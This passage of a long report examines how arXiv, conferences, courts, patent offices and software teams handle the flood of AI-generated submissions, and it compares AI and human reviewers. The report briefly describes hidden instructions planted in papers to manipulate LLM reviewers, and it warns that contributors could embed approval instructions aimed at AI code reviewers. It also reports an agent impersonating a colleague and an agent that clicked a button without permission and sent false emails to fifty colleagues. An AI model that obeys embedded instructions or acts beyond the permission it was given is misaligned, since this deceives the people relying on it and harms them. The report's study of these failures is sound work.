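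These figures count all submissions, whether people or AI wrote them. AI is probably not the only cause of the growth, since ICLR notes that machine-learning research was already expanding quickly before AI tools could do much of the work.

### Volunteer moderators at arXiv

Researchers use arXiv to share papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards and belongs in its category, but they don't referee it. September submissions grew by just under 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and then by about 40% a year until 2026. The later rate is higher than the 10% to 27% that Naito assumed in most simulations of overload. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every 4.5 papers.

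A fairly small share of authors send arXiv many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council (quoted in Gault, 2026). Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year:

- In October 2025, it began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains.
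- In January 2026, it began to require that first-time submitters get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until then, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026).
- In May 2026, it announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
- In October 2026, it limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time.

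According to CERN Courier (2026), the suspensions require what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real experimental results. This rule catches careless authors, but someone who deletes the note and checks the references can still submit a worthless paper, which a moderator then has to judge. Sigurðsson also says that the number of papers held back for closer checks has grown even faster than the rejection rate, so flagging more papers can add to the moderators' work.

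The October limit can be applied without judging quality, but people can get around it. It applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that members of large collaborations will take turns submitting. A group that produces junk could do the same, although each new submitter would need an endorsement.

Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. This is partly true, but moderators' time was already holding science back through the delays that Dietterich describes, which also affected authors who had sent only one paper. Avasthi also complains that rejected papers count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half an author's allowance for the month. That seems easy to fix, for instance by restoring the allowance after a successful appeal. Boboris calls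 the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

### Reviewers who used AI themselves

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned almost all of them. It classified 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test of reviews from 2022, before AI writing tools were widely available, classified nearly all of them as human-written, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 21%.

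If each paper had four reviews and the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one. The conference's records would still show four human reviews for each paper. An AI-generated review may contain good points, and the reviewer who submitted it may have read the paper, but the conference can't confirm from its records that anyone did.

ICLR decided that people alone could not find the bad reviews among more than 75,000. It ran two AI-text detectors and told the area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of each review. ICLR did not penalise reviewers merely for using AI, partly because the detectors make mistakes and partly because some reviewers had only used a model to improve their writing.

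*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers of ICML 2026, another AI conference, tried to catch reviewers who broke a ban on using AI. The ban applied to only some reviewers, all of whom had chosen it or said they would accept it. The organisers added an instruction to the PDF of every paper, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who followed the ban was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

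The trap caught 506 reviewers who had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. This figure doesn't measure all AI use, because many other reviewers had permission to use AI for some purposes, and the trap would miss anyone who rewrote the model's text. The organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders and deleted the reviews. Some area chairs then had to find replacements, so enforcement also used up some review capacity.

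### False references in accepted papers

False references are useful for studying review because researchers can check them without understanding the rest of the paper. In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag such references. Goldman reports that GPTZero, which sells a checking tool, then examined more than 4,000 accepted papers and found false references in at least 53. Each paper had at least three reviewers. The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper, since the author may have asked a model only to format the reference. That is fair, but apparently neither the authors nor the reviewers looked these references up.

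Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found a much higher rate of false references than GPTZero did. They used a program to check accepted papers from four conferences, counting a reference as false only if the cited work does not exist or the list of authors is substantially wrong. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two likely false references. GPTZero found at least one in about one in a hundred NeurIPS papers. The gap may be partly because a GPTZero employee confirmed every case by hand, while Russinovich and colleagues counted likely ones. The true rate could be anywhere between these figures, or higher if both methods miss some.

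Other checks also suggest that the problem is growing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one false reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Tay, a librarian, cites the GhostCite study, which found invalid or invented citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025, with an increase of 81% in 2025. In the study's survey of 97 researchers, about 42% said they copied reference data without checking it.

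The program that Russinovich and colleagues built cost about four cents per paper in one scan. At that price, checking all 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. But people still have to confirm what such a program flags. ICLR used a similar system, which produced many false alarms, such as references whose titles the authors had translated into English. ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it.

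Automatic checks could remove most false references from the literature without making the science more reliable, because a paper whose references are all real can still rest on data that nobody can verify. Peer review can miss problems this serious, and did so before language models were in wide use. Naito recalls a 2020 paper, based on unverifiable data, that led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine, a possible treatment for COVID-19.

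### Conference quotas

STOC's organisers worry about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the problem or the answer. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions and ended anonymous submission. They also made the papers public, partly so that reviewers could use AI without leaking a confidential manuscript. STOC requires authors to disclose substantial use of AI, but not help with grammar or clarity.

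Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The requirement puts most of the extra work on the author and tests whether at least one author understands the paper. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that would serve a similar purpose for AI companies.

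The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. They received 1,665, about twice the usual 800. The number might have been higher still without the rules.

ICLR has tried two quotas for 2027. Nobody may author more than 20 papers, and nobody may submit more than one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference. The first quota could hardly have prevented the growth in submissions, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 papers the year before. ICLR set the limit that high to protect junior researchers in large groups, who can't always control how many papers their supervisor joins.

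The second quota affects more people. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, so they added to the reviewing load without adding reviewers. About 40% of those submissions came from authors with more than one such paper. ICLR rejected a quarter of this group without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate at which it accepted papers by its own reviewers.

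A limit per person does not cap total submissions if the number of people submitting keeps growing. If 1,000 authors each send two papers to a conference with a limit of five, the limit changes nothing, and doubling the number of authors would double the number of papers. In the mathematical models of overload, a binding limit stops the growth in volume, but these quotas restrict only the heaviest submitters. They should work best where a few authors cause much of the load, which Dietterich says is the case at arXiv.

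### Who takes the blame in court

Lawyers are supposed to check the cases they cite, and the opposing side and the judge can check them again. In Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer filed a brief that cited cases a chatbot had invented, and in 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Naito describes a later case in which the trial court relied on invented citations in its order, and an appeals court had to set the order aside.

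Naito also cites Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is placed in the loop of an automated system and takes the blame for its failures without having had meaningful control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca don't fit this description well. They chose what to file and could have looked up a handful of cases in a legal database, so holding them responsible seems fair. A developer might fit it better if their company demands twice the output and they must approve dozens of changes a day and can't refuse any without falling behind. A junior co-author of an arXiv paper could also fit it. arXiv normally holds everyone who agreed to be an author jointly responsible for the paper, but the junior author may never have seen the references that a senior colleague added the night before.

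Blame is therefore a poor measure of how well review works. Fines give lawyers a reason to check their citations but don't give overloaded reviewers more time.

### Why striking cases can't give a failure rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. Many lawyers have made these errors, but we can't calculate from the database what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. For example, 1,000 filings with invented cases would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.01% of 10 million.

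The database also leaves out every invented citation that nobody noticed. If judges start checking citations more carefully, the number of recorded cases will rise even if lawyers make no more mistakes than before. News reports are even more selective, because strange or embarrassing cases are more likely to be covered.

Russinovich and colleagues avoid much of this problem by checking accepted papers whether or not anyone had complained. This gives a rate of false references in accepted papers, but not the share of faulty papers that reviewers catch. Suppose 50 accepted papers have false references. If reviewers had stopped 450 others, they caught 90% of the faulty papers, but if they had stopped only five, they caught about 9%. To measure that share, a conference would have to check every submission on arrival and then see which faulty ones its reviewers caught unaided.

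### Patent offices

According to Naito, a trade publication linked the Japanese surge of December 2025 to AI-assisted drafting. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether filings will stay at that level. Filings also don't all become work for examiners straight away, because applicants in Japan pay separately to request an examination. The fee is 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen for each claim (a statement of what the patent would protect), so a request for an application with ten claims would cost 178,000 yen. If applicants request examination for only some of the new filings, the review load will grow by less than 2.7 times.

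Frakes and Wasserman studied the effect of review time more directly. They found that US patent examiners searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and weaker ones, when promotions cut their hours per application.

The patent office evidence is stronger than most company records because the office's rule cuts the hours per application whether or not the applications are easy. In a software company, a reviewer may spend little time on a change because it is easy, or because the whole team is rushing and writing worse code, which makes the effect of review time hard to isolate. The patent examiners were also making real decisions in their normal jobs, unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments.

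Promoted examiners usually have more experience, which should improve their decisions. They may have searched less because they had become more efficient, but that would not explain why the patents they granted were less valid. A promotion may also change other things, such as an examiner's confidence or duties, so the study doesn't completely isolate the effect of time. It also concerns modest cuts in hours made by an employer, and a sudden surge in AI-written applications could have a larger effect.

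Patent offices can charge for long applications, but applicants adapt. Naito cites research on the European Patent Office, which in 2008 introduced extra fees for applications with many claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but rewrote them to keep the same breadth of protection. Applications grew longer for more than two decades under a fee schedule that charged for claims beyond the twentieth but barely for length. An AI drafting tool could make rewriting claims to fit the fee rules almost free.

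### Open-source projects

Few popular open-source projects have written rules for AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Rahman and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in review. This may be because projects with more active maintainers are more likely to write a policy.

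Some projects have removed the financial incentive to submit. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its payments for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. People could still report flaws without being paid. Ending the payments should deter someone who sends hundreds of automatic reports in the hope of one payment, but it also takes a reward away from honest researchers, including beginners who might have earned their first one.

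In the analysis by Afroz and colleagues, one-time contributors' merge rate fell about 18% below the expected level, which suggests that newcomers already find it harder to get their work accepted. Research from before AI agents shows why a project might accept this. Pinto and colleagues found that casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A busy maintainer could therefore ignore almost half of all contributors and lose very little code. The project would lose more later if some of those people would have become maintainers. Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed people whose pull requests had not been accepted, and about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

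### What each rule costs an honest newcomer

Quotas need not burden newcomers much if everyone gets the same allowance. Few people need to post more than two papers to arXiv in their first month. ICLR's one-paper rule is harder on newcomers because it applies only to papers without an established author. A newcomer with two good papers must hold one back or find a qualified co-author. ICLR admits that this lets senior researchers trade "gift authorships" for work they did not do, and that the rule may also affect experienced researchers from other fields. At STOC, the five-paper limit might hurt students whose supervisor works on many papers, according to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026).

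Disclosing AI use can put honest people at a disadvantage. Most of the reviewers that Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they demanded more evidence for AI-written code, so a contributor who admits to using AI faces a stricter review than one who hides it. Software can't reliably determine who is telling the truth. Naito cites a study in which widely used detectors misclassified more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. A newcomer who writes in a second language could therefore be accused of lying after an honest disclosure.

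Fees are hardest on people without an employer or a grant to pay them. Identity checks such as arXiv's endorsement rule are usually free, but the applicant has to know someone established in the field or persuade a stranger to help. That is easy for a doctoral student at a large university and much harder for an independent researcher. However, people who have already posted in a section don't need another endorsement to post there again.

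Closing to submissions is the bluntest option because it turns away good and bad work alike. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI, though it still considered some empirical research on AI in society case by case. According to the server's director, Cohen (2026), the pause lasted about three months and gave moderators some relief and time to write a policy. A short pause on one subject does limited harm if authors can post elsewhere, but a court can't close to new cases in the same way.

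An equal quota therefore seems the fairest of these rules to newcomers, but it is the least effective against many people who each submit one poor paper. STOC's video deals with that problem better because every submission requires some effort from a person who can explain it. However, Computational Complexity raises the concern that reviewers will judge non-native speakers of English by their talks, which would put some newcomers at a disadvantage. Reviewers could reduce that risk by using the video only to check that the author understands the work.

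## Tests of AI reviewers and of selective human review

Quotas and videos reduce how much people have to review. A software team can also have AI review every change and people review only some, as the company that ordered a doubling of output began to do. How safe this is depends on how many errors the AI misses and whether the changes that need human review reach a person.

### How an AI reviewer works

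An AI code reviewer is usually a language model with the same tools as a coding agent. It receives the proposed change, the author's description and a copy of the codebase. It reads the changed lines, searches for other code they affect and lists possible faults, which it can check by writing and running tests. It then drops findings that look trivial or doubtful, ranks the rest by severity and posts them as comments, sometimes with a recommendation to accept or reject the change.

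In the online shop, the AI might notice that the page for cancelling an order checks who placed the order, but the new page for changing the address doesn't. It could confirm the fault by creating two test customers and having one redirect the other's parcel. AI reviewers seldom run such tests. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, logged the actions of ten models during reviews. About 75% of the actions were reading or searching, and 8% were running code.

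### How many errors AI reviewers find

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. An AI reviewer got credit only if it reported the bug in one of its five top-ranked comments.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older or smaller models, along with Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 past changes with one known bug each.

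| Study | Errors to find | AI reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs that people found after the merge | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Wrong changes that passed the original tests | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% |
| Pereira and colleagues | One known bug per change | GPT-5.2, after criticising its own review | 33% |
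| Pereira and colleagues | One known bug per change | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |

The scores vary partly because the models differ in age. In Yang and colleagues' test, the overall result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, which was released about five months later. Older models' low scores are therefore a poor guide to how well current models perform.

Shen and colleagues used a newer model but a harder set of errors, since the original tests had missed every wrong change. Their labels may also be too strict. For 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

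AI reviewers' bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. A reviewer could find the rest only by knowing how other parts of the system worked or by running the code. Bugs were also harder to detect in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of work.

In Yang and colleagues' analysis of six leading models, the models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Giving the models more files to read would not fix most of these failures, because they had already opened the faulty one.

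### False alarms

An AI reviewer that rejected every change would catch every error, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Shen and colleagues counted 27 wrongful rejections in 315 reviews of correct changes, or about 9%. In most of these, the reviewer objected to behaviour that the project's official fix also has.

The harm depends on how common errors are. Suppose an AI reviewer catches half of all faulty changes and rejects 9% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, it rejects 10 faulty changes and 88 correct ones, so about nine in ten rejections are mistaken. If 167 are faulty, roughly the rate that stricter tests found in AI agents' changes to Django, it rejects 84 faulty changes and 75 correct ones. As coding agents improve, a larger share of the AI reviewer's rejections will be mistaken unless the reviewer improves too, and people may start to ignore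 its rejections.

Asking an AI reviewer for more findings can also take up more of people's time. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to be comprehensive, it found 5.3 percentage points more of the bugs, but its average number of findings per review rose from about 3.1 to 4.6. The researchers did not measure how many of the extra findings were wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts could make models more likely to criticise correct code. The time spent reading extra findings may help explain why developers who use AI review do not report less difficulty keeping up.

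*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports the share of AI systems' criticisms of scientific papers that a panel judged clearly false. On astrophysics papers, the share was below 9% for all but two systems. On machine-learning papers, it was below 10% for six of nine systems, and the highest was 22.7%. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false criticisms of the machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also reduced its total criticisms from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

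A high share of useful comments doesn't show that an AI reviewer is good at finding bugs either. In Pereira and colleagues' test, Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, they still miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, two reviewers who each miss a share m jointly miss

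m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 20% and r = 0.5, they jointly miss 12%, three times as many as independent reviewers would.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers strongly tend to miss the same bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs in a single review. An agent that combined three separate reviews by the same model found about 61%, at roughly 3.6 times the cost. If the three reviews had missed bugs independently, together they would have found 92%. Combining reviews from three different models did no better, at about 60%.

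This gap exaggerates the models' shared blind spots, since the combining agent may have discarded correct findings or ranked them below the top five. Some bugs are also hard for any reviewer to find. Even so, a company that pays for a second model should not expect it to catch most of the errors the first one missed.

Misleading information can lead different models to make the same mistake. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A comment in the code and the author's description both stated what the code was supposed to do, and the models treated these statements as evidence that it did.

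Shared mistakes can cause false alarms too. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents that all agreed there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of them were assigned to challenge such claims. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. A test gives reviewers new evidence, whereas another reading of the same code may only repeat the same reasoning.

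Models also overlook errors in work they have produced together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one task, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer.

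Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so the sample leaves out tasks in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. They also relied on a language model to do the annotation. The study therefore can't show how often agents miss their own errors, or whether they would have noticed the same errors in another model's work. It does suggest that self-review is weak protection, which matters because nearly all agent reviews of agent-written code in the open-source records were of the agent's own work.

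### Sending uncertain cases to people

An organisation can save human time by having people check only the answers that the AI is unsure of. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. The policy accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The share of correct final answers is

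R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers accepted automatically, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of referred cases that the clinician gets right.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews a year at 10,000 cases a year.

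The difference arises because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two systems each get 73 of 100 answers right, and each refers its 30 least confident answers to a clinician, who gets 90% of them (27) right. If the first system's referrals include 15 of its 27 errors, 58 of the 70 answers it keeps are right, and the total is 85. If the second system's confidence is no better than chance, its referrals include only about 8 errors, so about 51 of the answers it keeps are right, and the total is about 78.

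Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. They aimed for 81% on the first half as a safety margin. By their formula, referring cases at random would have required people to review about 48% of either system's answers. Using stated confidence therefore reduced the share people had to review by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

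These savings depend on the clinician's accuracy on referred cases, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% and did not measure. Referred cases are likely to be harder than average, and reviewers in the experiments with planted errors often scored much lower than 90%. If the clinician in the example got only 60% of the 30 referrals right, the first system's total would fall from 85 correct answers to 76, just three more than it got right alone. The system's confident mistakes would also reach patients' records unchecked. Even at the 76% target, nearly a quarter of the final answers would be wrong.

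### Human decisions at three points

People can also check a long task at a few important points instead of reading all the output. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this over 280 runs. In each run, AI agents carried out a complete social-science research project.

The main experiment had 200 runs across four datasets, from modern health surveys to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In half the runs, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything, including writing the code for the analysis. In the other half, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper. Three experts judged the results without knowing which workflow had produced them. They found a critical failure in 72% of the fully automated runs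 and 16% of the others.

Because the second workflow differed in two ways, the researchers used the other 80 runs to test human decisions and fixed programs separately. Each combination had 20 runs.

| Workflow | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|
| Human decisions and fixed programs | 20% |
| Fixed programs only | 35% |
| Human decisions only | 45% |
| Neither | 70% |

Using fixed programs and human decisions together reduced the failure rate from 70% to 20%. Adding human decisions to the fixed programs prevented three failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. The main result is therefore good evidence for the whole workflow but weaker evidence for human decisions by themselves.

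The definition of failure also favours the human workflow. The researchers counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed paper. This makes sense for protecting the public from flawed research, but a person who refused every paper would have had a perfect score. By a narrower measure, the study could not credibly show cause and effect in 35% of the runs with human decisions, compared with 69% of the automated ones. Human decisions and fixed programs improved the research, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

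In one study, the agents tried to estimate how a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A statistical check showed that the insured group and the comparison group were already following different trends before the scheme began. In early drafts, the AI reviewers understated this problem and suggested ways to fix it. The person making the final decision, however, concluded that the study could not show cause and effect and declined to publish it. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long such decisions took, so the experiment does not show how much human time the workflow saves.

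### Routing changes by risk

Software teams can use risk to decide which changes a person must read. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team that adds an AI-written summary to every pull request, with a list of what might break and a risk assessment. Reviewers spend less time on style and more on overall design. They can also approve a change on the condition that it passes its tests, which spares colleagues in other time zones a 12-hour wait.

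Yang and colleagues recommend cheap AI review for small changes of a single kind, and stronger AI plus careful human review for large or mixed ones. They would let AI approve a change without human review only if the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. This advice fits their finding that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes, but size is not a reliable measure of harm, since the missing ownership check in the online shop might be a single line.

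Boonstra reports that she asked an agent to create a button, and the agent then clicked it without her permission. The click activated an old email program, which sent false messages to fifty colleagues. Her team now has a separate program check an agent's permissions before the agent uses a tool.

An AI risk assessment can also repeat the coding agent's mistake. If the agent left out an ownership check that the address page needed, a similar model may fail to detect the omission, rate the change as harmless and keep it from human reviewers. A team can reduce this risk with fixed rules, such as requiring a person to review any change that affects payments, logins or customer data. It can also have people review a random sample of the changes rated low-risk to estimate how often the rating is wrong.

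### Comprehension audits

A company whose employees read fewer changes may end up with nobody who understands its systems. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test for this at leading AI laboratories. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains a model. The contribution might include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. The auditors would then question the people responsible in a meeting that might last 90 minutes.

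The staff would have to explain in depth the design, the code's behavior and the reasons for their main decisions. They would also need to know the results and any failures. They could use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Different people could answer different questions, as long as someone understood each important part. Short notice and follow-up questions would make it harder to cram.

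If the group failed, the company would have to pause any release, even for internal use, that depended on the contribution until the staff could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose the right to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not face discipline, since fear of punishment would encourage people to hide what they didn't know.

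Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If staff fail to understand a share f of contributions, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With f = 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The audits would probably miss a single dangerous contribution that nobody understands. A person who can explain a system well can also overlook a silent defect in it.

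Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't fully understand why large AI models behave as they do, so the audits would require only the level of understanding normal in the field. Auditors also need as much expertise as the people they question and months of access to confidential work, which makes them expensive and scarce. If the laboratory pays them or can end their access, they may hesitate to report a failure. Bodkin and colleagues therefore prefer mandatory audits in which the laboratory doesn't choose its auditor. The proposal is untested, and they suggest a pilot without binding penalties as the next step.

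### Should human code review end?

Newman and colleagues quote instructions from the software company StrongDM that forbid people to review its code. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and from the open-source project Debian require a person to review every pull request.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues for ending mandatory human review, on the grounds that requiring it for AI-written code is the worst of both arrangements. Developers at large companies already spend 10% to 15% of their time on review. As agents write more code, reviewers either delay releases or approve changes without reading them, which gives a false sense of safety. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review most changes, with people reviewing high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

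The records of silent approvals and the detection rates both support part of this argument. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best AI reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs, while human reviewers had found 50%. The 50% partly reflects how the researchers built the test, but they found a similar balance in the projects' histories. If review were only for finding bugs, replacing an average human reviewer in these projects with a current model could well be an improvement.

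Keeping both looks better still, since people and the AI together would have found 82.1% of the bugs. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the AI at spotting severe bugs. However, this total depends on people reviewing just as carefully when they know an AI has already looked. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a finding that reviewers with AI help noticed more minor issues but no more serious ones. They still want people to make the key decisions, from the creation of a pull request to a later evaluation of the review, because the team must understand the code and answer for it.

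Monperrus replies that agents can explain each change on request, which may teach more than a busy colleague's comments. But an explanation helps only if someone reads and understands it. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need mentoring or pair programming to replace them. Monperrus also argues that teams should settle the overall design in separate documents and meetings, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller matters. That is reasonable for planned decisions, but a reviewer may be the first to notice that a change departs from the design.

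Monperrus also accepts that models may share blind spots and proposes requiring several independent reviewers to agree. Yang and colleagues found only small gains from combining models, which makes this proposal less reassuring. A dishonest contributor could hide instructions in the code that tell an AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus calls this an unsolved problem, and the hidden instructions at ICML showed that a similar trick can work on AI-written reviews of papers. Open-source projects that accept code from strangers therefore have more reason to keep a human reviewer than companies whose own staff submit every change.

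## Formal specification and what has been proved with it

Formal verification uses proof to check code, whereas human and AI reviewers read the code and miss some errors. A person writes or approves a formal specification, which states in a mathematical language what the program must do. An expert or an AI agent then writes a proof that the program does it, and a small trusted program checks every step of the proof. If the proof passes, the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to test.

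Proving that code meets a formal specification could greatly reduce the review load. An agent might write ten thousand lines of code overnight. If a person has approved a one-page specification and the proof passes, nobody needs to read the code to trust that it has the properties on that page, though the proof gives no assurance about anything else.

### The case for proofs instead of review

Programmers could verify software this way long before language models, but the proofs took so much expert time that few did. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI makes proofs easier to produce and also more necessary, because there is so much more code to check. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". Language models sometimes invent things, but this does less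 harm in a proof than in other work, such as a legal brief, where an invented case can get past a judge. A proof with an invented step fails the check, and the agent has to try again.

Galois, a formal methods company, applies the argument to security in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It hopes that developers will prove vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch the next one. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) goes further and concludes that proof checking eliminates the need for human code review. That conclusion is too strong, since finding errors is only one purpose of review.

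*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, recommends agreeing on and verifying specifications for eight to ten core components, such as operating-system kernels and databases, before generating code from them. It estimates that this would take 100 to 120 person-years. It argues that specifications contain errors at least as often as code does, and that these errors cost the most when found late. Unlike Kleppmann, it predicts that language models will help with little beyond early drafts.

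### Specifying a sorting program

Sorting a list is a standard example because everyone knows what the result should look like. Let x be the list that goes into the program and y the list that comes out. A first specification might be "the output is in order":

yᵢ ≤ yⱼ whenever i < j

A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. An agent could submit that program with a perfectly valid proof. Adding "the output contains the same items, equally often" excludes it:

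count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every value v

Here count(v, y) is the number of times v appears in y. For the input [3, 1, 3], an empty output fails the second condition because 3 appears twice in the input but never in the output. The output [1, 3] also fails it because one 3 is missing. The unchanged list [3, 1, 3] meets the second condition but not the first, and only [1, 3, 3] meets both.

For a list of numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely, but they don't limit the program's running time or memory use. Some verification methods prove only that any answer the program gives is right, so a separate proof has to show that it always finishes. If the items are customer records compared by surname, the conditions also allow two customers called Smith to appear in either order, which may or may not matter, depending on the business.

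The same two lines apply to a simple ten-line sorting program and to a heavily optimised one of a thousand lines. Someone who has approved those two lines can accept the optimised program without studying how it works.

### From specification to checked proof

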